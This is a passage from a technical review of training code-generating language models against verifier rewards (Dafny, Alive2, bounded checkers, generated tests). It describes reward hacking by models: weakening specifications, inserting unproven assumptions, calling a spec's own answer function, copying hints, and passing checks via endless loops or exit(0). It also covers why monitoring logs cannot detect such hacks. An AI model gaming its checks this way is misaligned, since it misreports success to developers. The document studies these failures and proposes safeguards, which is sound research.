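Here N_c is the number of obligations in category c, e_c is the number that failed, and w_c is the category's weight. Only categories that occur in the task count. When the policy writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety conditions. A program that fails only one postcondition scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. A complete proof scores 1 plus a bonus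 of 2, so it receives far more reward than a nearly complete one.

The counts N_c come from the task and are fixed before the policy starts. Otherwise the policy could raise its score by adding obligations that are trivial to prove, such as the loop invariant "true".

On 124 held-out Dafny tasks, this training raised the share of verified programs from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. With the same settings but a reward of 1 or 0, the share reached 71.0 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to groups in which every attempt fails, where the graded reward can still rank the attempts. This may not fully explain the difference, because the two rewards led to similar final rates, 76.7 and 75.2 percent, when the policy only had to add a proof to code that was already correct, even though it started from a similar rate of 67.4 percent. Both results come from the checkpoint that scored best on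 the held-out tasks themselves, so they are somewhat optimistic.

A bounded checker could give similar credit for a program with many assertions, since tools such as Kani report each check separately. An equivalence check like the one for `count8` depends on a single comparison at the end, so the safety checks are the only other parts to reward.

### LLM-VeriOpt: Alive2 inside GRPO

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a bounded checker's verdict directly as a reward. They trained Qwen-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to do the work of `instcombine`, an LLVM pass that replaces short instruction sequences with more efficient ones. The model receives one unoptimized function in LLVM IR and rewrites it. Alive2, the bounded checker, then checks whether the new version is a valid replacement.

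The functions come from the test suites of two compilers, LLVM and GCC. Fang and colleagues ran `instcombine` on each function and kept it for training only if Alive2 proved the result equivalent to the original. They dropped functions on which Alive2 found a difference, met undefined behaviour or timed out, and they also dropped very long functions. This left 34,190 training pairs. They built a separate test set of 4,386 functions in the same way.

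The basic reward for an output is:

```
r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b
```

- **t** is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise.
- **a** is 1 if Alive2 proves the new function equivalent to the original and 0 otherwise, so an inconclusive verdict counts the same as a wrong function.
- **m** is 1 if the output is identical to what `instcombine` produces.
- **b** is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the text is to the `instcombine` version. It is a BLEU score, a measure from machine translation based on shared word sequences.

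The possible rewards are then:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b |
| Right format, not verified | 1 + b |
| Verified, different from `instcombine` | 2 + b |
| Verified, identical to `instcombine` | 4 |

Because b is at most 1, similarity can't raise an unverified function's reward above a verified one's, so the BLEU term is safer than a similarity score used in place of correctness. It gives the policy some guidance among failed attempts and breaks ties among verified ones. But an unchanged copy of the input is also verified and earns 2 + b, more than any failed attempt to improve the code. Only the terms m and b make a copy earn less than a successful optimization.

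Applying GRPO to the small model directly often failed, because too few of its outputs passed. Fang and colleagues therefore trained four models in sequence:

1. **Model Zero** learns by GRPO with the basic reward. Its purpose is to produce mistakes. Fang and colleagues collect its wrong outputs during training, together with Alive2's error messages.
2. **The Warm-up Model** learns by imitation from these examples. Some show a correct answer straight away, and others show a wrong attempt, Alive2's message and the corrected code.
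3. **Model-Correctness** continues with GRPO. Before its final answer, it writes a first attempt and predicts Alive2's verdict on it. A correctly predicted pass earns 1, and a correctly predicted error earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely the predicted message matches the real one. A wrong prediction earns nothing. The final answer earns the basic reward on top.
4. **Model-Latency** no longer writes predictions and no longer gets points for resembling `instcombine`. Its reward depends on speed, but only if Alive2 verifies the function.

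In the last stage, let u be the speedup over the original function and U a target, set at the 80th percentile of the speedups that `instcombine` achieves on the training set. The reward is:

```
( min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1)) )^γ     if Alive2 verifies the function and u > 1
0                                   otherwise
```

The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large gains. If γ were 2, a function that achieved half the target gain would earn a quarter of the reward. A copy of the input has a speedup of exactly 1, so it now earns nothing.

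The outcomes on the test set changed as follows:

| Alive2's result | Qwen-3B before training | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 73.2% | 89.9% |
| – copies of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| – changed functions | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Different behaviour | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The total share of verified outputs greatly understates the improvement. Before training, more than three quarters of the verified functions were copies of the input, which pass because any function is equivalent to itself. The share of outputs that the model changed correctly rose more than fivefold. The share whose behaviour differed from the original also rose slightly, but only because the model now attempts a change almost every time. Among outputs that were not copies, that share fell from 9.8 to 5.5 percent.

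Fang and colleagues estimate that the trained model's code runs 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, and that `instcombine`'s runs 2.39 times as fast. They added up the delay that LLVM's cost model assigns to each instruction, rather than timing the programs. Where Alive2 did not verify the model's version, they counted the original function. The trained model beat `instcombine` on 20.1 percent of functions, lost on 22.6 percent and tied on the rest. Taking the better version of each function gave a 17 percent gain over `instcombine` alone. Some of the losses look elementary. For example, one test function always returns −159, and `instcombine` reduces it to that constant, while the trained model left seven arithmetic instructions in place.

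The 89.9 percent figure measures how often the model's output passes Alive2, the same checker that supplied the training reward. The figure would also have risen if training had taught the model to write functions that Alive2 wrongly accepts. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of its limited handling of loops. They don't say how many times Alive2 unrolled loops, only that changes appear "within a few bounded unrolls". The bound probably matters little for this task, because `instcombine` mostly rewrites short sequences without restructuring loops. It would matter much more if the reward were for vectorizing loops.

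The training set excluded any function that Alive2 could not handle together with its `instcombine` version, and the test set apparently did too. The low share of inconclusive verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how often Alive2 would be inconclusive on ordinary code, where long functions and complicated loops are common.

Tests would have been a weaker basis for both the reward and the evaluation. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that combines passing tests with running faster than the compiler gcc's output at a high optimization level. The trained model passed the tests on 96.0 percent of programs, with an average speedup of 1.47. That pass rate is higher than LLM-VeriOpt's, but it covers only a sample of inputs, and no equivalence check showed how many passing programs were wrong on other inputs.

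### Rewards from tests that symbolic execution generates

In *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*, Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025) used CrossHair to write additional tests for APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. Of the 5,000 training problems, 2,012 have only one test, so a program for one of them can only pass or fail completely.

CrossHair needs the types of a function's arguments, which the APPS solutions don't declare. Sakharova and colleagues inferred them by running each reference solution on sample inputs. They dropped problems without sample inputs, as well as solutions that were not a single self-contained function, which left 2,402 problems. CrossHair then explored the reference solutions and produced an input for each path it found.

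These inputs cover the paths of the reference solution, not those of the program the policy writes. The policy's program may contain a special case that the reference lacks, and the tests may miss it. In the counting example, CrossHair would find arrays with and without zeros, but `count_ref` has no branch that treats 256 zeros differently from 255.

The paper reports that the mean number of tests per problem rose from 1 to 5 and the median from 5.16 to 7.22. It appears to have swapped "mean" and "median", because the median of whole numbers is either a whole number or ends in .5.

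Following an earlier system called CodeRL, Sakharova and colleagues had the policy write 100 programs for each problem and ran them on the new tests. They then trained a second model, the critic, to predict from a program's text whether it would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass every test. They computed the policy's reward from the critic's predictions rather than directly from the test results.

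The better of their two critics predicted the right category 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for CodeRL's original critic. The paper doesn't specify which tests supplied the correct answers for this comparison. If the new tests did, the original critic was at a disadvantage because it had learned from different tests.

The better critic hardly improved the policy. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five programs for a problem passes all its tests, was 4.37 percent with the new critic and 4.23 percent with CodeRL's, a difference of three or four problems out of 2,500. The new policy did better on problems of medium difficulty and worse on the easiest. Training with the other new critic raised pass@5 only to 3.44 percent, from 3.33 percent before reinforcement learning.

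Sakharova and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poorly chosen training settings or differences between training and test problems. The critic is another likely cause. Even the better critic was wrong more often than right, so much of the information from the tests never reached the policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the tests would work as a direct reward. The models were also very weak by current standards.

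*CoTran* (Jana, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses generated tests more directly, to train models that translate between Java and Python. Jana and Ganesh (2025) explain the method in *Neuro-Symbolic Techniques for LLM-based Code Generation, Translation and Auto-Formalization*. The tool Symflower analyses the original Java program with a solver and writes tests for it. These tests run only on Java, so after one model translates the program into Python, a second model translates it back. The reward is the share of tests that the resulting Java program passes.

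CoTran also gives partial credit for code that doesn't compile, based on the position of the first error. If the error is at the third of eight tokens, the compiler reward is 3/8. CoTran's rate of correct translations was higher than that of CodeT5, a similar model without this feedback, by 12.9 percentage points from Java to Python and 14.9 points from Python to Java. A translation counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, and both gains include the effect of the compiler feedback.

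The round trip can make the reward misleading. Suppose the Java program keeps its count in an 8-bit variable that wraps around. Python's integers don't wrap, so a translation that uses an ordinary integer behaves differently on long arrays. But if the second model uses an 8-bit variable when it translates the program back to Java, every test passes and the incorrect Python program earns the reward. A correct Python program can also lose its reward because the second model translates it back incorrectly.

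Jana and Ganesh also present RLSF (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback). It gives the policy a separate signal for each token rather than one number for the whole program, so an update can target the lines that caused an error. For C++ code, the signal combines the lines where the compiler reports errors with the share of tests passed. They report that code from a two-billion-parameter model trained this way compiled 35 percent more often than code from GPT-3.5 and was functionally correct 17 percent more often. Despite the name, this feedback involves no symbolic execution. A counterexample from a bounded checker could in principle supply similar detail, since it shows how each variable changes during the failing run.

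### Training on a verifier without a bound

Dafny does not bound loops, so when it accepts a program, the specification holds for inputs of every size. `count8` could not pass a check against an exact specification of the count. But the policy has to write loop invariants and other proof steps as well as the program, which makes success rarer. A program can also earn the reward without doing what was intended if the specification is too weak.

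The Veri-Code Team (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. The first version of the reward gave points if the result compiled and if Dafny verified it. The share of verified outputs rose, but the specifications got weaker because the models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny could not prove. For a counting function, "the result is at most n" would earn as much as a statement of the exact count.

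The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks this with two implications:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  new precondition
reference precondition  ⇒  (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and its guarantee about the result must imply the reference's guarantee. "At most n" fails the second condition when the reference gives the exact count. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. On 300 programs assembled from several functions, the largest model produced verified output 14.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent after imitation learning alone.

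The reference specifications in the training data came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a weak reference still sets a low standard. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a reward that instead uses tests to measure how well a specification rejects results the program can't produce. For example, for an array with one zero, the specification "at most n" would wrongly allow a result of 0. On a related set of programs, this reward led to stronger specifications and a larger verified share than a reference-based reward did, for models of four sizes.

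In Tan's thesis, the specification is given and the model writes the program. The first experiment used 618 programming problems translated into Dafny, with another 265 for validation. The average validation reward of a model with seven billion parameters rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Since a program that only compiled could earn 0.1, between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified at that peak.

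Some of the success came from poor specifications. The specification for a problem about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, and the trained model returned 0. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan's reward gave nothing to programs that changed the specification or switched off verification, but these programs did neither, so they earned the full reward. Tan looked closely at only five validation problems, so we know that such exploits occurred but not how much of the gain they explain.

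Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 problems and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. On these, the average validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filter also removed easy problems, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure cheating alone. Harder problems leave more groups in which every program fails, so the cleaner reward gave the policy less to learn from.

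A third experiment gave the model up to four attempts and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt t received a reward of 0.75^(t−1), and changing the specification reduced the reward by 0.5 points. The share of problems verified within four attempts rose from 5.4 percent to 31.1 percent. In the thesis's summary, the starting figure is 9.7 percent, but that is the final average reward of the second experiment, which used a smaller model and a single attempt.

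The policy learned little about repairing its proofs. In a sample of 90 validation successes, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, more than half of the runs that began with a failure later had their code shrink to empty or nearly empty. Ma and colleagues had more success with a somewhat larger model and up to 20 turns per problem. On Dafny tasks, the share of runs that recovered after a failed first submission rose from 38 to 54 percent during training.

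Ma and colleagues also guard more strictly against changed specifications. An automatic audit compares the specification in each submission with the original and looks for commands that make Dafny assume something without proof. A program that verifies only because its specification was changed scores between −1 and 0, and one with a forbidden assumption scores at most −2. At the start of training, 10 to 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. The rate fell to almost zero for the largest model.

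In one run, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and inserted an assumption, which led Dafny to accept the program. After the audit rejected the program, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The audit recognizes only the constructs on its list, so its reliability depends on how complete that list is for each language.

The audit also cannot detect a specification that was too weak from the start, or one that describes something other than the code in use. Ma and colleagues tested the second case with bugs from real Python projects. The model had to write a patch for each project and a separate Nagini program that captures the required behaviour and contains the proof. At best, the trained model's Nagini programs passed verification in 88.1 percent of cases, but its patches passed the projects' hidden tests in at most 72.5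 percent.

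## Whether training exploits what the bound leaves out

Suppose a model writes the counting function with a `while` loop but omits the line `i++`. The function then runs forever on every array except the empty one. A checker that cuts loops off at the bound without reporting it discards all of these runs. Only the empty array reaches the comparison with `count_ref`. Both functions return 0 for it, so the program passes at any bound.

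Bounded checkers accept other wrong programs. `count8` fails only on arrays longer than most bounds. Some programs fail because the real machine differs from the checker's model, for instance in the size of a `long`.

All these errors are systematic, meaning they depend on the program, not chance. If a checker gave the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, running it three times and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 3 percent. But a bounded checker passes `count8` every time, so repeating the check doesn't expose the error. In training, the policy receives the full reward whenever it writes that program.

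The errors a checker accepts also differ in how many tasks they work on. Using a counter with too few bits doesn't raise the reward on tasks that involve no counting. But if the checker silently drops paths that exceed the loop bound, an endless loop passes on almost any task whose property is checked after the loop. An update that makes endless loops more likely on one prompt can therefore raise the reward on many others.

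### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya and colleagues analyze training with a fixed checker, where the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a program, and q the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Moya and colleagues track the log-odds z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise exactly when q rises.

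Every program is either correct (G), an accepted error (H) or rejected (N). For each of these groups, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that probability by the largest percentage. Then:

```
dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N)  +  q |s_H − s_G|² ]
```

The dot between the brackets is an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

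Moya and colleagues call the term with q "hack bias", and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so each update reinforces them more as they become more common.

The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures a side effect of learning to pass. It is positive if the changes that favour correct programs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct programs. Suppose most of the rejected programs are long. Training then favours short code, and a program that ignores large inputs may be shorter than a correct one. Leakage can also be negative, and if negative leakage outweighs the hack bias, the share of accepted errors shrinks.

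A growing share of errors among accepted programs doesn't always mean fewer correct programs, because the checker also accepts more programs. If p is the probability that a program is accepted and q is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, the probability of an accepted, correct program is p(1 − q). This falls only when 1 − q shrinks by a larger factor than p grows.

### A policy with three programs

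The smallest example is a policy that can write only three programs for a prompt. One is correct and has probability 0.10. Another, like `count8`, is correct only within the bound and has probability 0.20. The checker rejects the third, which has probability 0.70. The policy is a softmax in which each program has its own parameter θ and a probability proportional to e^θ.

The expected reward is p = p_G + p_H = 0.3. A small increase in θ_H raises p_H at the rate p_H(1 − p_H) and lowers p_G at the rate p_G·p_H, so it raises p at the rate p_H(1 − p). The same calculation applies to θ_G. Since z = θ_H − θ_G, this gives:

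```
dθ_G/dt = p_G (1 − p) = 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07
dθ_H/dt = p_H (1 − p) = 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14
dz/dt   = (1 − 0.3)(0.20 − 0.10)   = 0.07
```

Both accepted programs earn the same reward, but the policy writes the wrong one twice as often, so the wrong one gets twice the push. The general formula gives the same result. For this policy the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so their sum is 2q − 1. Here q = 2/3, so the sum is 1/3, and multiplying it by p(1 − p) = 0.21 gives 0.07. The sum is positive whenever q, the share of errors among accepted programs, is above one half, and q then grows.

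As the wrong program pulls ahead, its advantage increases. The sum of the three parameters and the difference e^(−θ_G) − e^(−θ_H) both stay constant during training, and together they determine the whole path:

| Accepted by the checker | Correct program | Right only within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 97% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| approaching 100% | approaching 0 | approaching 1 |

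Correctness rises early in training, but starts to fall once the checker accepts about three quarters of the output, even as the reward continues to rise.

If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the correct program starts at 0.20 and the faulty one at 0.10, the log-odds change at (1 − 0.3)(0.10 − 0.20) = −0.07. The same path then leads to the correct program, which reaches 0.87 when the checker accepts 97 percent. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the starting probabilities alone determine which program comes to dominate.

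Moya and colleagues offer the softmax case as an illustration and don't claim that every neural policy behaves this way. In a language model, the parameters that produce one program also produce others. If the model chose between a narrow and a wide counter independently of everything that affects the verdict, the reward would not affect the choice. The leakage would be exactly −q times the squared difference, which cancels the hack bias, and the share of errors would not change.

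With a bonus for speed, correct programs and faulty ones that pass the check no longer earn the same reward. An 8-bit counter can be faster than a wider one, because a processor can update more 8-bit counters with one instruction. If the faulty program earns a reward of 1.1 and the correct one earns 1, the softmax policy eventually settles on the faulty program, even if the correct one starts out more likely. LLM-VeriOpt's last training stage rewards speed this way, so its results depend heavily on how few errors Alive2 accepts.

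### What unknown verdicts change

Moya and colleagues assume that the checker accepts every correct program. Bounded checkers often violate this assumption because they run out of time. The growth condition still holds among accepted programs if we replace all correct programs with only those the checker accepts, but the result can be worse.

Suppose the correct program has probability 0.20, split between a form with many branches (0.12) and a form without them (0.08). The checker times out on the branching form and gives it no reward. An incorrect program that the checker accepts has probability 0.10. Correct code is twice as common overall, but the incorrect program is more common among accepted programs, at 0.10 to 0.08. Its log-odds against the correct form without branches therefore change at a rate of (1 − 0.18)(0.10 − 0.08), or about +0.016, and it comes to dominate.

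Unknown verdicts also make progress harder to judge. Accepted errors can become rarer while correctness falls. This can happen if the policy learns to write more correct programs that pass, but stops writing an even larger number of correct programs that the checker can't handle.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring a training run does not guarantee that a developer will notice incorrect programs the checker accepts, even with a record of every prompt, program, verdict, parameter and gradient. Their argument compares two worlds with the same checker and the same random choices. Everything the checker accepts is correct in the first world, but some of it is wrong in the second. The policy writes the same first program in both worlds, receives the same verdict and makes the same update, and every later step matches too. The two records are therefore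 identical, so an alarm that relies only on the record is wrong in at least one of the worlds.

Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. The record would be the same whichever of them were correct, so it's impossible to guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct programs. Limiting how far the policy may move in each update has the same weakness, because it doesn't use information about correctness either.

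The proof applies to methods that use no information about the task beyond the verdicts. A C programmer who reads `count8` can spot the narrow counter, and a deeper check can find a counterexample. Both add information about correctness that the record lacks.

### Experiments with checkers that accept too much

Moya and colleagues tested their theory on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model was first trained on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of its answers on test prompts, but only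 2.2 percent were correct. The hint made cheating unusually easy, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary code.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a milder effect without planting a hint. Their models explained why a rule had allowed or blocked an action by naming the relevant features of the situation, such as the tool or the target domain. Each rule covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could compute exactly which features mattered. One of the faulty rewards checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones.

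A four-billion-parameter model trained with a faulty reward learned in 150 steps to name more features than it needed. In one of two runs, the average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On 96 test cases, the model from that run scored 0.940 on the faulty reward, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the faulty reward did worse than the exact one in all ten runs. The difference was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three runs it was within two standard errors of zero. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its size, and the task was also explanation rather than programming.

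An experiment on logical rules is closer to program checking. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked them for a rule that separates the two. A proper rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But a model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests only the given trains accepts this list, which gives no information about any other train.

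Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. One copy used this checker, and the other used a checker that first renamed all the trains, so a list of names no longer passed. With the first checker, the training reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the second checker, there was almost no gap. Since the runs differed only in the checker, this is good evidence that the weaker check caused the gap, although there was only one run of each kind.

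*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for code, with a much more reassuring result. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one version the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and in the other it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Like a bounded checker, the original tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Zhang specified the main analysis in advance and ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

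Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the larger ones. But on problems outside the training set, the model trained on the larger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. About 15 percent of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the larger ones, and this share barely changed during training. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failures and judged about 48 percent to be real errors. Some of the failures were caused by problems with the larger tests.

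Before any training, the model already wrote wrong programs with the same kinds of errors on the same problems. In about one in eight of the groups that contained a passing program, every passing program failed the larger tests, so the whole positive update for those groups reinforced suspect code. Such programs still did not become more common. They did not become more common in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models either, though for one of those models the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

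These results fit the difference between narrow counters and endless loops. Copying a hint, naming every feature and listing the trains each work on every prompt, so each prompt reinforces the same habit, whereas the errors in Zhang's experiment were mostly specific to one problem. This is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also differed in task, model size and training length. But it suggests that developers should worry more about general ways to pass a bounded check than about single faults like the one in `count8`.

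### Evidence that imperfect checkers are good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the tests in a similar experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model. In their main series, they reversed all the test results for a group of programs with some probability. At rates of up to 20 percent, the average validation score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results, but the 95 percent interval at the 20 percent rate ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40 percent and above, the score fell substantially.

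GRPO tolerates such errors because they largely cancel out. Reversing a group's results also reverses every program's score in that group. If this happens to one group in ten, one update in ten pushes the wrong way and cancels a correct one, so on average 80 percent of the signal remains. Reversing results for individual programs does more damage. At a rate of 10 percent, it reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

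In the counting example, errors do not cancel out, because `count8` and `count_ref` always get the same verdict when the bound is below 256. The verdicts therefore provide no signal to distinguish them. Plesner and colleagues note that their artificial errors do not model persistent blind spots. Their tests with language models as checkers come closer, and the results depended on the checker. In one run each, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter checker.

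A theory of random errors can also mislead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, summarises a result from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) about the share of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If this difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning down, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. A useful bounded checker rejects most wrong programs, so its overall difference is easily positive, but the difference is zero for the choice between `count8` and `count_ref`.

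Even random errors may do lasting harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for them, using two small models on school mathematics problems. Having the models write more answers per problem did not close the gap in accuracy.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptance of wrong answers had worse effects. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, the models wrote the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below the level reached in normal training.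 When the word was "python", they wrote code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how compatible the rewarded behaviour is with correct answers, and how often the model shows it before training. By that account, programs like `count8` should lead to a plateau rather than a collapse, because they have to be correct on every input within the bound. Endless loops under a silent cut are more like "python", since a policy that learns to write them stops solving the task.

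The initial rate of accepted errors was a poor predictor of the damage from training. In one version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. When it accepted only those on one side, it let through fewer errors at the start, but the result was worse. A low rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a bounded reward is safe.

### The missing experiment

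No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy against the same checker at different bounds. In the nearest match, *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026), an agent adds helper assertions to hardware proofs until a bounded result becomes a complete proof. One candidate reward was the depth that the bounded proof had reached. On recorded runs, the depth after the agent's first edit ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one in 62 percent of pairs, compared with 76 percent for the paper's own measure of progress, which became the reward. This shows that depth is a rough sign of progress towards a proof, but it doesn't show how a policy responds to a fixed bound.

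Zhang's design would suit the missing experiment well. Two copies of a model could train on the same C tasks, one with a bound of 16 and one with a bound of 256. A deeper check or a proof could then measure how many accepted programs are wrong. The tasks should include some where a simple mistake appears only between the two bounds, as in the counting example, because otherwise finding no difference would mean little.

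### Safeguards during training

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for each safeguard rests mainly on argument. Three faulty programs help to compare the simplest ones: `count8`, the loop without `i++`, and a function that calls `exit(0)` before it returns, which ends the run before the comparison. Helff and colleagues mention forced early termination as a trick that models already use to pass tests. The starting point is a check with a silent cut on arrays of up to 16 bytes, which passes all three programs. Adding one safeguard at a time gives:

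| Program | Unwinding assertions | Arrays up to 256 bytes | Test that a run reaches the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count8` | passes | fails | passes |
| Loop without `i++` | fails | passes | passes |
| Calls `exit(0)` | passes | passes | fails |

Unwinding assertions take little compute and rule out the endless loop, which is probably the most dangerous of the three because it works on so many tasks. They don't catch `count8`, because no run on 16 bytes exceeds the bound. If the specification sets no limit on the length, they stop both `count8` and `count_ref` from passing, so the policy gets no reward for either.

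Unwinding assertions can also train the policy to end its loops too early. If the property is only memory safety, a function that stops after 16 bytes passes at a bound of 16 for arrays of every length, while a correct function fails the unwinding assertion. Comparing the function with `count_ref` prevents this, because the loop in `count_ref` would also go past the bound and fail the assertion.

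The vacuity test in the last column catches `exit(0)` but not the missing `i++`, because the run on the empty array still reaches the comparison. A stricter test would require at least one run for each length from 0 to 16 to reach it. The training system has to run this test on every program, not just once per task, because the program can determine which runs reach the comparison.

Giving no reward for an unknown verdict stops the policy from earning reward by exhausting the solver. Wrong programs that get a definite pass still earn reward, and as the branching program example showed, the rule can help them overtake correct code. It also leaves more groups without a passing program. Partial credit like that of Ma and colleagues can help in those groups, but with a bounded checker it is safe only if it comes from conditions the checker has settled.

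If the bound varies at random, faults beyond the usual bound sometimes lower the reward. Suppose one check in ten covers arrays of 256 bytes. `count8` then earns 0.9 on average, while a correct program earns 1. In the softmax example with starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, the log-odds still move towards the faulty program at first, at 0.052 instead of 0.07. The policy eventually converges to the correct program because only that program earns the full reward. If half the checks cover 256-byte arrays, the log-odds move towards the correct program from the start, at −0.02. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

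Random bounds work only if the deep checks finish. If they time out on correct programs, the correct and faulty versions both get no reward whenever the bound is large, and the correct version loses its advantage. Using the same bound for all programs in a group also helps, because it keeps a correct program from scoring below a faulty one just because it got the harder check. A program whose fault lies beyond even the largest bound, such as one with a 16-bit counter, still gets the full reward.

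Deeper checks or proofs can take far more time per program if they are run only on a random sample of accepted programs. If a deep check takes a hundred times as long as an ordinary one, running it on 1 percent of accepted programs at most doubles the total checking time. A proof by induction is better still, because it covers arrays of every length.

The penalty has to offset the reward that faulty programs get when they escape the sample. Suppose the deep check covers a quarter of accepted programs. If a program that fails it gets 0, the faulty program still averages 0.75, and in the softmax example the log-odds still rise at first. With a reward of −3 for failing, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, the same as for a rejected program. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, the penalty would have to be −99, and such rare, large penalties make the updates erratic.

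Moya and colleagues use the sample differently. They calculate the change that would make the known errors less likely, then remove the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. In the experiment with the copied hints, this correction raised the share of correct answers from 2.2 to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. However, each audit revealed the true answer. A deeper bounded check isn't guaranteed to do that, and a failed proof attempt may not settle whether the code is correct.

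Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When training would otherwise have reached a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the loss. When training would otherwise have collapsed, they needed it on every second step.

Sampling also lets developers estimate what share of accepted programs are wrong, which they can't do from the training record alone. If 300 accepted programs, drawn at random from the current policy's output, all turn out to be correct, developers can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 1 percent. This estimate applies only to that policy and those tasks, so developers need new samples as training continues. If the deep check always skips long programs because they take too much compute, the sample isn't random, and errors in long programs can spread without being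 counted.
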